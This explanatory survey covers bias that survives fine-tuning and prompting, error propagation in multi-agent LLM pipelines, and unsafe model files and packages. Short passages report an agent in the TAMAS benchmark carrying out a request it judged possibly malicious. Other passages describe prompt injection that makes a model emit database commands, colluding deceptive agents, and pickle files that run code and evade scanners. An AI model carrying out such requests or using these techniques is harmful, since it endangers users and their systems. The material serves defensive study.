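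Their main test was co-reference, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence contains "he" or "she" and mentions two occupations, and the model has to choose one of the occupations. In half of the sentences, either could be correct. *Selection bias* is the difference between how often the model chooses an occupation when the pronoun is "he" and when it is "she". The researchers measured it first from the model's plain next-word predictions, and then with a multiple-choice prompt.

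Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models. Mackraz and colleagues found that the correlations stayed at 0.92 or higher whether they told the models to be fair or biased. In question answering, Sivakumar and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

They also tried to reduce the bias with several prompting methods. With Llama 3 8B, an instruction to promote gender equality lowered the average selection bias from 27.8% to 25.8%, but asking the model to first explain possible stereotypes raised it to 29.0%. The table gives the correlation with intrinsic bias for the two most effective methods.

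| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Ask first with neutral placeholders | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| State reversed stereotypes as facts | −0.62 | −0.80 | −0.56 | 0.87 |

Placeholders cut the average bias to 5.7% in one model, but the correlation stayed high in the others. Prompting with opposite stereotypes, such as the statement that all drummers are women, reversed the direction of the bias in three models. A negative correlation doesn't mean that a model is fair, and Llama 3 8B still had an average bias of 18.1% with this prompt.

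The high correlations are less alarming than they look. Apple's researchers deliberately used the same measure for both tests, because mismatched measures could have hidden a link in earlier studies. But they also used the same sentences, which makes the second test largely a reformatted version of the first and a high correlation easier to get. The correlation can also stay high when much of the bias disappears. In Llama 3 70B, a plain prompt reduced the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, while the correlation was 0.94.

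The effect of prompting depends on the kind of sentence. In Llama 3 8B, prompting lowered the bias from 27.7% to 7.3% in sentences with only one correct answer. It raised the bias slightly, from 46.0% to 48.7%, in ambiguous sentences, which gave the model no basis other than the stereotype for choosing an answer.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used a task much less like the intrinsic test. Eight recent models guessed the social status of people with certain Chilean surnames, then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. The probability of high status that Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned was 62 percentage points higher for surnames associated with the elite than for common surnames. But replacing a common surname with an elite one on the same application hardly changed its score. In five of the eight models, the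 difference was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no model clearly favoured applicants with elite surnames.

Across the models, the strength of the association had a correlation of only 0.20 with the effect on decisions, but eight models are too few to rule out a link. The applications also came with clear evidence, and most of the prompts gave explicit scoring weights, which real employers may not do. Still, these models had the association and it mostly didn't affect their decisions, although nobody had changed their parameters.

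### Do unchanged weights explain the difference?

These results probably differ partly because fine-tuning changes the weights that make the decision, so the task's data can replace a stereotype, while prompting leaves those weights unchanged. But changing the weights isn't enough to remove a bias. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The intrinsic biases before and after had correlations of 0.98 or more, and Falcon's average bias fell only from 30.9% to 29.5%.

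LoRA, which trains a small add-on and keeps the original weights fixed, offers another test. If fixed weights preserved bias, models fine-tuned with LoRA should be less fair than fully fine-tuned ones. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent difference. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the add-on also changes how the model computes its answers.

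Work on image models suggests a better explanation, that a bias can survive fine-tuning when the new data lacks the feature it relies on. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) starts with a linear classifier, where each training step adds a multiple of the input to the weights. Suppose the first input measures an animal's shape and the second is 1 if the picture contains a yellow square. The pretrained weights are (1, 2), so the classifier relies heavily on the square. If no picture in the new dataset has a square, the second input is always 0, so fine-tuning can change the first weight but the second stays at 2. To lower it, the developer needs pictures in which the square appears and doesn't predict the label.

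This also fits the language results. The toxicity classifier stayed biased about identity terms that never appeared in its fine-tuning data, and ordinary instruction data probably contains little that contradicts stereotypes about occupations.

Salman and colleagues confirmed the idea with real networks. They added yellow squares to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, pretrained a network on them, and fine-tuned it on other datasets without squares. The network remained sensitive to the square, strongly if they trained only the last layer and less so if they trained every layer. Adding squares at random to the new data removed the sensitivity only when every layer could change. So the developer has to both let the relevant weights change and provide examples that cause training to change them.

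Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, measured how many fine-tuning examples it takes to remove bias inherited from a pretrained model. They pretrained one network to tell men from women, and control networks on other features, then fine-tuned every layer on 11 attributes of faces. With 1,024 images, models fine-tuned from the gender network were more biased than those fine-tuned from the controls for only four of the attributes. The difference disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and at about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

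Small changes to the fine-tuning data also helped. In one test with another pretrained network, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in this data. Raising their share to 30% reduced the gap in false alarm rates between men and women from 46 to 27 percentage points, with no loss of performance.

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most layers, but that can't be the whole reason. In one of Salman and colleagues' experiments, a network pretrained mostly on old men and young women still linked age with gender after they fine-tuned every layer on 10,000 faces balanced by age and gender. The choice of attribute may matter. Wang and Russakovsky left age out of their study because it looks different in men and women, which could make it harder for a network to separate age from gender.

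### Where to correct a bias

A company that fine-tunes a model should start with its own data, since most of the bias in the biography classifiers came from the fine-tuning data. It should add examples that contradict the stereotype. Deleting every mention of a group can leave the base model's association untouched, as happened with the toxicity classifier. A company that only writes prompts can't remove the association, but it can give the model clear criteria and relevant evidence so that the model has less to guess.

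A developer can correct the base model once for everyone who uses it, but this works best when combined with a correction downstream. Arzaghi and colleagues also used Llama, without changing its weights, to supply features to a simple classifier that predicted employment. The gap in favourable predictions between men and women was 8.4 points. It fell to 7.1 with a corrected base model, to 8.0 when they added copies of the training examples with the gender switched, and to 1.4 with both. When they fine-tuned Llama instead, the two corrections together hardly changed the gap.

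Correcting the pretrained model isn't enough if post-training adds bias of its own. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training, are one possible source. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models give higher scores to answers that go against stereotypes of race and religion, but to answers that agree with stereotypes of gender and profession. These tendencies can cancel out in an average, so a model with an overall bias score near zero may still have both.

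Choosing a base model by its bias score is also unreliable. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten tests on ten leading models and finds that the tests rank the models differently. A developer learns more by testing the decision the finished system will make.

Adversarial training against crafted inputs doesn't address these biases, because the classifier can make errors on unaltered biographies, and a stereotyped answer can be as stable under attack as a fair one.

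A trainer could instead define the permitted change as switching a person's gender, and penalise the model if its answer changes. Arzaghi and colleagues' extra copies do something similar without searching for the worst case. On their own, these copies significantly improved only one of three fairness measures. In ordinary text, the trainer would have to change all the other words that reveal gender, such as those Baksi and colleagues removed.

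*Adversarial debiasing* trains a model so that a second model can't predict a person's gender from the first model's features. It is a different method from adversarial training, despite the similar name. It usually needs labelled examples from a particular task, so it suits the developer of a hiring tool better than the developer of the base model.

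## How errors travel through chains of models and agents

An error can spread through an agent pipeline without changing any model's weights. Each *agent* is a model with a particular job, such as reading company accounts or reviewing a draft. An agent with no defect of its own can still give a wrong answer, because a wrong number from the previous agent looks just like a right one.

Researchers usually study how errors spread with *error injection*. They deliberately alter one agent's output, let the rest of the pipeline run, and follow the change through to the final answer.

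### What the next agent can do with an error

Suppose a research agent reports that a manufacturer's costs were $71.2 billion, when the accounts give $63.1 billion. The next agent might look up the figure and correct it, or copy it. It might amplify the error by using the figure to calculate a profit margin and a growth rate, producing two more wrong numbers. Or it might write that supply problems had pushed up costs. That sentence is based on the wrong number but doesn't contain it, so nobody can compare the number with the accounts.

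An agent can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for both directions when they estimate, after a pipeline has run, how likely the receiving agent is to be wrong:

```
estimated risk  =  σ( b + (1 − r)·δ₀ + r·δ₁ )
```

Here r is the estimated probability that the sending agent was wrong, b summarises the signs of uncertainty in the receiver's own output, and σ turns any number into a probability. The exchange between the two agents shifts the risk by δ₀ if the sender was right and by δ₁ if it was wrong. A receiver that corrects errors has a negative δ₁. The closest earlier method assumed that a less reliable sender could never lower the receiver's estimated risk.

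With b = −1, δ₀ = −1 and δ₁ = 2, the receiver's risk is 12% if the sender was right and 73% if it was wrong. If r is 0.3, the formula gives 25%, while averaging the two probabilities directly gives 30%. The formula is therefore an approximation, but it stays quick to compute when an agent has many senders.

In tests on pipelines of four small Qwen3 models, this method predicted wrong final answers better than the receiver's text alone did in 46 of 54 comparisons. The average gain was about 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the exchange between two agents contains a little extra information about errors.

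### How often agents repair and harm

A *repair* turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a *harm* does the opposite. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) counts both in pipelines where a planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor works it out, and a critic reviews the result. The table gives repairs and harms as a share of all questions.

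| Model | As executor: repair / harm | As critic: repair / harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% / 0.25% | 2.66% / 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% / 0.25% | 3.04% / 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% / 1.33% | 5.20% / 0.89% |

These rates depend heavily on how many errors each model could repair. They match counts on AGIEval, a set of exam questions, where as planners GPT-4o was wrong on 40% and Gemini on only 7%. Claude, as executor, received plans from all three models, but Gemini received them only from Claude and itself. If each planner's accuracy was the same in every pipeline, Claude repaired about half of the wrong plans it received, Gemini about one in seven, and GPT-4o about one in twelve. Gemini's rate may be low because it mostly had to check its own plans, and a model is likely to repeat its own mistakes.

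Across all eight pipelines, the planners were wrong on these questions in 377 of 2,104 attempts. Later agents corrected a wrong answer 179 times and changed a right answer to a wrong one 30 times, which left 228 wrong final answers. At least 198 of those had been wrong at every stage, so most of the final errors began with the planner.

Barrak also argues that a structured handover, with fixed formats and a record of each agent's answer, prevents errors from spreading. On programming questions, it raised the accuracy of a pipeline of three Claude models from 61% to 98%. However, Claude's accuracy on these questions was 96% as the planner in the structured pipelines, compared with 54% on its own. The planner answers before any handover, so most of the improvement must have another cause, perhaps the new prompts or answer format.

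### The hallucination snowball

Multiple-choice answers stay easy to check at every stage, but most pipelines produce text. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied what happens to a wrong number as agents rewrite it. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) Their pipeline had four agents, all running on GPT-4o mini:

1. A researcher extracts figures from a company's official filings.
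2. An analyst calculates changes and ratios from the researcher's figures.
3. A writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words.
4. A reviewer checks the report for internal consistency, without seeing the filings.

Singh and Pawar ran 140 questions and injected 346 errors into the researcher's output. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They tried to find the errors at each stage in two ways. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to any source documents, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones.

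| Output checked | GPT-4o | Number comparison | Either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the analyst turned raw figures into calculated ones, because a checker then has to work backwards to find the original number. The reviewer made little difference. A better detector helps up to a point. At the first stage, Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the errors, while the much newer Qwen3.5 397B found 87.0%. Most of the models found errors in dollar amounts harder to catch than errors in percentages, because a large company's costs can plausibly be 15% higher or lower.

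The drop from 72.0% to 50.9% reflects more than how hard the errors became to detect. All the percentages are shares of the original 346 errors, so errors that the writer left out of the final report seem to count as undetected. The effect could be large, because when the researchers ran a similar pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash without any checks, only 60.7% of the errors were still in the final report. Some of the 23.7% that neither method found at the end may therefore have been harmless by then.

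The reviewer's poor result is also weak evidence about its judgement, because it had nothing to compare the figures with. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of 1,191 runs with injected errors, says that to show an agent relied on an error *despite contrary evidence*, testers must confirm that the agent could see valid evidence against the error before it first used the false fact. The snowball experiment shows that this pipeline passes on errors, but it can't show that the reviewer would have ignored the filings if it had seen them.

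### Checks at each handover

Singh and Pawar tested the Gemini pipeline with no checks, with one check after the last agent, and with a check, or *gate*, at each of the three handovers. Every check used the same program, which compared numbers with reference values and allowed a 2% difference. When a gate found a wrong number, it added a note correcting it for the next agent.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at each handover |
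|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without any of the injected errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because the check at the end could flag an error but no later step could correct it. Its 58.4% is therefore in effect a second measurement of the pipeline without checks. They did not test a late check that sent the report back to the analyst, which might have done much better.

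The gates also had a list of correct values, which many real pipelines lack. With it, they raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions. Correcting the errors was harder than finding them. In 87 of the 266 cases, the later agents dropped the wrong number but didn't replace it with the right one, which left gaps in the report and probably explains the lower quality rating. The rating model scored reports only on consistency, so a fluent report based on a false figure could score higher than a correct one with a gap.

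### The Markov formula and its flaw

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors survive. They treat an error as moving through four states: a raw fact, a calculated figure, part of a narrative, and finally invisible. In a *Markov process*, the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. The chance of surviving the whole pipeline is then the product of the chances of getting past each gate:

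```
P(survival)  =  s₁ × s₂ × s₃  =  0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893  =  0.106
```

The three gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, and s is the share each gate missed. Multiplying the three values of s gives 10.6%, well below the 16.2% of errors that survived in the experiment. The researchers attribute the difference to number formats and rounding that interfered with the gates.

A more basic problem with the formula is that the multiplication works only if s₂ is the share of errors the second gate misses among those that got past the first. The measured 48.3% is instead a share of all 346 errors, including those the first gate had already caught.

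In the study, the first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three gates together caught 76.9%. Of the 85 errors that got past the first gate, 80 also got past the other two. According to the formula, only about 37 should have done so (0.483 × 0.893, or 43%, of the 85).

The gates missed largely the same errors, probably because they all used the same program. Suppose 25 of 100 errors are in a format the program can't read. Each gate misses those 25 and catches the rest. Multiplying the miss rates of three gates gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2%, but 25% of the errors get past all three. Agents can have the same problem when several models share an error.

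With the correct rate for errors that passed the first gate, the product is 0.246 × 0.94, or 23.1%, which is the share of errors that no gate caught. Only 16.2% of the errors survived into the final reports, so at least 24 dropped out although no gate had caught them. The formula's 10.6% therefore estimates neither the share that went uncaught nor the share that survived, and there is no good reason to trust the paper's forecast, from the same formula, that 8% to 12% of errors would survive in a six-agent pipeline with gates.

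The overlap also affects where to put a check. Singh and Pawar recommend putting effort into the first gate, since it caught nearly as many errors as all three. But catching an error didn't always remove it. After the first gate, 70.2% of the errors were still in the analyst's output, compared with 92.2% without gates. After the second gate, 24.6% were still in the writer's output, compared with 65.9% without gates. The second gate found few new errors, but its repeated warnings may have led to fixes for many of the old ones. Testing a pipeline with only the first gate would have shown whether they did.

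A more careful calculation would allow for failures with a common cause. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives each agent a range of failure rates instead of a single number and combines the ranges in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which. Such a network can include a shared cause, for example a matching program that every gate uses. The result is a range for the whole system, and an assessor can see how much of its width comes from limited evidence about the agents.

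All the snowball experiments used one kind of document and a single straight chain of agents running on small or older models. The survival rates could be quite different in a newer system, or in one that passes figures between agents in a table instead of in sentences.

### Chains in which errors shrink

Passing an answer through more agents can also make it more accurate. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer questions in turn on ten topics, including DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire, and tracked the false claims that arose without being injected. They split each answer into single claims and used reference facts and a judge model to score how poorly the claims were supported, on a scale from 0 to 1.

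The average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in chains of three, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two. The researchers also matched each claim with its closest counterpart in the next answer to see what happened to it.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| False and kept | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Amplified | 7.3% |
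| True, but then distorted or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed into something else | 1.6% |

Some of the improvement came from later agents removing details. They removed true details along with false ones, so factual accuracy fell slightly in chains of three agents, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The order of the models explains another part of the drop in scores. The paper's averages imply that GPT-5.3 always answered first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The lower score at the end could mean that errors shrink along a chain, or only that Llama makes fewer unsupported claims. In a separate test of all six orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and 0.33 to 0.34 when it answered last, so seeing the other models' answers seemed to help. Chains that ended with Llama still had the lowest scores, at 0.26 to 0.27.

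These results don't contradict the snowball study, because the agents had much more information. Each one saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and could draw on its own knowledge of DNA or Roman history. An analyst that receives only a colleague's summary can't know what a company's costs were. It is unclear whether the improvement continues in longer chains, because Jamshidi and colleagues planned tests with five and seven agents but give no figures for them.

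### How the layout affects the damage

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested groups of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents in which one agent made mistakes. Accuracy fell by 23.7 points in linear groups, 10.5 points in flat groups, where no agent is in charge, and 5.5 points in hierarchical groups. The paper attributes the smaller drop in hierarchical groups to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same answer and can notice when one is wrong.

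A hierarchy did much worse when the messages themselves were damaged. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, dropped, delayed, cut short or corrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. They confirmed that 15,882 faults reached their targets. Of these, 89.4% had a recorded effect on later agents and 80.2% ended in failure. Flat groups still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential groups and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

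Nearly all of the flat groups' advantage came from cases where the fault was in passing evidence to the agent that makes the final check or decision. In flat groups, that agent could often get the evidence another way. This may also explain why hierarchies came first in one study and last in the other. A hierarchy protects against a faulty agent if the top agent receives several independent answers, but not if all the evidence reaches it in one message.

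Switching to a flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, while switching models rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. A developer who wants a pipeline to keep working when messages are lost should therefore start with the layout. Zhou and colleagues also tested ways of recovering lost evidence, which worked only when the fault had left at least one path to the evidence intact.

About one in five failures gave no immediate sign that anything had gone wrong. When part of a message's content was missing, the share rose to 76.2%. The receiver got a message that looked normal and carried on, much as the writer in the snowball study did.

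*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that error amplification was 17.2 times as high for agents working independently as for a single agent, and 4.4 times as high for agents with a central coordinator. However, error amplification had no significant link with performance in the paper's statistical model, which covered 260 configurations.

### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

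Testing every possible error in every layout would take too many runs. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shortcut called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), which measures how each agent responds to errors and then calculates what the whole pipeline will do.

The measurements come from paired runs of the same question, one with an injected error and one without. A judge model compares the two versions of every agent's input and output and scores the difference from 0 to 1 on each of four kinds of error, including factual errors and hallucinations. REPA then fits two sets of numbers for each agent, one for how much of a change in the source material or in earlier agents' messages gets into the agent's input, and one for how strongly the agent's output changes when its input does.

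```
change in output  =  M × ( B × injected change  +  sum over senders of [ A × change in sender's output ] )
```

M is the agent's own response, B is its direct exposure to the injected error, and A is its exposure to each sender. With four kinds of error, these are tables of numbers, because one kind can turn into another. For example, a factual error in the input may come out as an unsupported claim.

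An example with one kind of error and two agents shows how the parts combine. Suppose the injected change is 0.8 and both agents read the altered document. The first agent has a B of 1 and an M of 0.5, so its output changes by 0.4. The second agent has a B of 0.3, an A of 0.9 for the first agent's message, and an M of 0.6. The error reaches the final answer along two paths:

```
document → agent 2:             0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6              =  0.144
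document → agent 1 → agent 2:   0.8 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6    =  0.216
total change in the final answer                             =  0.360
```

Developers can also use the calculation to compare remedies. Halving the first agent's response affects only the second path and lowers the total to 0.252. Halving the second agent's response affects both paths and lowers the total to 0.180, so the second agent is the better place for a check in this example. In larger pipelines, REPA adds up every path in the same way.

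Yu and colleagues tested this on six layouts with three Qwen models. REPA's predictions of which conditions would produce the largest changes had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measurements. A direct regression from the injected error to the final answer, which ignores the intermediate steps, reached 0.47.

REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the changes. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, barely better than direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26. Part of its advantage in ranking may also come from knowing where the error entered. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points when all the agents that read the task received the error, but only by about 2 to 4 points when a single agent did. The direct regression used one formula for both situations, so it could not distinguish them. A separate regression for each would have been a fairer comparison.

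The measurements also depend on the judge model. When the researchers checked their judge against GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, agreement was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucinations, where 1 is perfect. But the 0.84 comes from an earlier scoring procedure that this check didn't cover. In that procedure, the judge received information about the injected error and an instruction not to use it as evidence. If the judge used it anyway, the spread of errors could have looked more regular than it was.

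A large change isn't always harmful, either. If two runs contain different but equally severe false statements, REPA's measure would still record a difference between them. To find out whether answers get worse, an assessor has to score their accuracy separately.

Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose one agent to receive relevant documents. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points compared with providing no documents, and used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent worked better on two of the three models, but used nearly twice as many tokens as giving them to one. These tests had no injected errors, so the 19-point gain measures the benefit of the documents rather than any reduction in the spread of errors. The researchers also didn't test giving the documents to a randomly chosen agent, so it is unclear how much REPA's choice contributed.

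Another test did compare REPA with a random choice. The researchers disabled some agents, which lowered accuracy from 32% in the healthy pipeline to 17%, and could restore only one. Restoring the agent that REPA selected raised accuracy to about 31%, closer to the healthy level than restoring a randomly chosen agent did. This is better evidence that REPA can find a weak point, although a disabled agent that returns only a placeholder is much easier to spot than one that makes subtle mistakes.

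### Whether adversarial training reduces the spread

Nobody seems to have shown that adversarial training of individual agents reduces the spread of errors through a pipeline. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, covers MAGIC, which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The survey describes MAGIC as useful evidence for adversarial safety training, but calls the robustness of multi-agent systems underdeveloped and counts only a handful of benchmarks for it. A direct test would run the same pipeline with the same injected errors before and after adversarially training one agent.

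Good results for a single agent may not carry over to a group. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, concludes that these systems inherit their agents' weaknesses and add new ones that arise when the agents work together. In some of its tests, an agent noted that a request might be malicious but carried it out anyway.

Adversarial training may also have limited benefits for ordinary errors. It can teach a model to ignore hidden instructions in retrieved content, because the model can learn never to take orders from such content. But a wrong cost figure from a research agent isn't an order, and the analyst is supposed to use the figures it receives. Training the analyst to distrust them could help it repair more errors, but could also make it reject correct figures more often.

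Another option is to correct the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that looks for misleading sentences in agents' messages and rewrites them. It was designed for malicious agents that work together to deceive others, but like the gates in the snowball study, it acts on an error before the next agent can build on it.

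## Unsafe files and packages in the model supply chain

Models are distributed as files, and users need software to load and run them. Both the files and the software can have defects unrelated to what the model has learned. A malicious file can take over a computer as soon as someone loads it, and a flaw in a popular software package can affect every program that depends on it, whichever model the program runs.

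### How a model file can run code

Many model files use *pickle*, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the loading program carries them out. Some of these instructions call functions on the user's computer. These calls normally do jobs such as rebuilding a table of weights from stored data, but a malicious file can use them to steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the computer.

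In 2022 Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, released SafeTensors, a file format that contains no executable instructions. The file starts with an index of each table's name, shape and position, and the rest is numbers, so the loading program only has to copy them into memory.

Code in a pickle file runs during loading, before the model has received any input, whereas a learned backdoor is in the weights and needs a trigger. The weights in the same file may have no defects. Adversarial training can't remove the code, because it changes only the weights, and loading the file for training would run the code. Converting the file to SafeTensors removes the code but keeps any learned backdoor.

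A safer format doesn't guarantee safe loading either, since the loading program can have flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws that let an attacker run code through loading tools promoted as secure. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular machine-learning library.

Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads of such repositories had risen from 500 million to 2.1 billion in two years. But 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered SafeTensors, so many users may never have opened the pickle file.

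### Tracing 16,977 flagged models

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed unsafe models into other people's software. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in automatic scans. The scans look for code that runs on loading, unsafe operations that run later, and backdoors built into a model's design. The researchers then traced the models in four ways:

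1. They searched GitHub, the main site for open-source code, for each model's exact name.
2. They checked whether the projects they found also published software packages.
3. They read the tags in which Hugging Face users can name the model that theirs was made from.
4. They looked for the models' names in the code of applications hosted on Hugging Face.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
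|---|---|---|
| Open-source code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned children | 136 (0.8%) | 419 children |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in all four places. It had 594 references in 449 projects, five of which published ready-to-run software containing it. It was also in 82 hosted applications, and 24 other models were fine-tuned from it.

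Fine-tuning normally writes a new file, so code hidden in the parent model's file doesn't automatically end up in the child's. Children more often inherit the parent's file format. Only four of the classifier's 24 children had switched to SafeTensors. Of the other 20, several triggered warnings and most had not been scanned.

Of the 419 child models in the whole study, 43 (10%) were flagged. Protect AI had scanned at least 1.4 million repositories, so only about 1% of models in general have a flag. This rough substitute for a control group suggests that models with flagged parents are more likely to be flagged themselves. This could be because parent and child came from the same software library, rather than because one infected the other. Among the 3,765 flagged models with a recorded parent, only 57 had a flagged parent, so most of these problems seem to have entered after the base model.

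### Why a reference is not an exploit

A reference shows only that a model's name appears in a program. The program may never run that line, or it may load a SafeTensors copy of the same model.

The flag could also be wrong. The flagged model with the most references was one that Hugging Face made for testing software. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of 1.4 million harmless models, those 14,000 false alarms would make up most of the database.

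Nguyen and colleagues also examined how programs load the flagged models. In 553 places, the loading method matched the flagged weakness and the program left out or turned off a safeguard, or used a function that had none. This count is probably too high, because a program that leaves out a setting may still be protected by the library's defaults. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has restricted pickle files by default since late 2024, and Keras turns on safe mode by default for its current format. However, none of the recurring code patterns included a check that the file was authentic.

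The count of 419 children, by contrast, is a lower bound. The tag that names a model's parent is optional, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Some of those are original base models, but the count omits any that are children of a flagged model, as well as children on private servers.

### Counting along a dependency graph

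Software packages have better records, because a package has to list the other packages it needs. A *dependency graph* combines these lists. Suppose package P has a flaw, and five other packages depend on it directly or indirectly:

```
layer 1:   A needs P        B needs P
layer 2:   C needs A        D needs A and B
layer 3:   E needs D
```

The flaw reaches two packages in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third, for a total of five. D counts once, although the flaw can reach it through A or B. Counting routes instead of packages would give seven. The total includes C even if C is safe because it uses only the parts of A that never call the flawed code.

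*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) examines 13,486 packages related to language models and 180 known vulnerabilities. On average, a vulnerability affected 8.3 packages in the first layer, 142.1 in the second and 237.8 in the third. The medians were only 3, 5 and 31, so a few very popular packages account for the high averages.

An unsafe-loading flaw in older versions of transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, reached 1,336 packages. The breakdown by layer is less clear, because the paper counts 16 packages as directly affected but elsewhere reports that 1,043 packages directly need a later version of transformers.

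Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a vulnerable package doesn't harm a program that never calls the flawed code. The 1,336 is therefore a count of packages to check, and it excludes private applications. A flawed package is also simpler to repair than a defect in the weights, because installing a corrected version removes the flaw without retraining.

### What causes the vulnerabilities

Most security flaws in language-model software are ordinary programming mistakes. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classified 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects and found that 431 (81.5%) were mistakes of this kind, such as letting a user read files outside a permitted folder.

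The other 98 were classed as specific to language models, although 16 were mostly ordinary access-control faults in tools for managing models. Another 28 came from unsafe loading of model files. Six were memory errors in programs that read model files, which can occur even with safer formats. About two thirds of the 529 reports came from a single site that pays people to find bugs, so the mix partly reflects where those people chose to look.

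Adversarial training could help with at most a small part of this list. In 24 cases, an attacker could use a prompt to make the model write harmful output, such as a database command, which the surrounding program ran without checking. Training might make the model less likely to write such output, but the program would still run whatever it received.

Wang and colleagues also examined 63,243 language-model services on the public internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely.

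### Scanners and restricted loaders

*Scanners* check a file for signs of malicious code before a user loads it, usually by comparing the file's instructions with a list of forbidden functions. *Restricted loaders* open the file but allow only functions on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues tested two tools of each kind, including their own PickleBall, on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

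| Tool | Malicious models missed | Harmless models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall (restricted loader) | 0 | 51 |

ModelScan, one of the scanners that Hugging Face uses, missed some of the malicious models because they called functions that weren't on its list of forbidden ones. A list of approved functions avoids this problem but blocks legitimate models. PyTorch's loader, which uses such a list, rejected 95 harmless models, all from four software libraries that need functions outside the list. At least one of these libraries turns the protection off so that its models will load.

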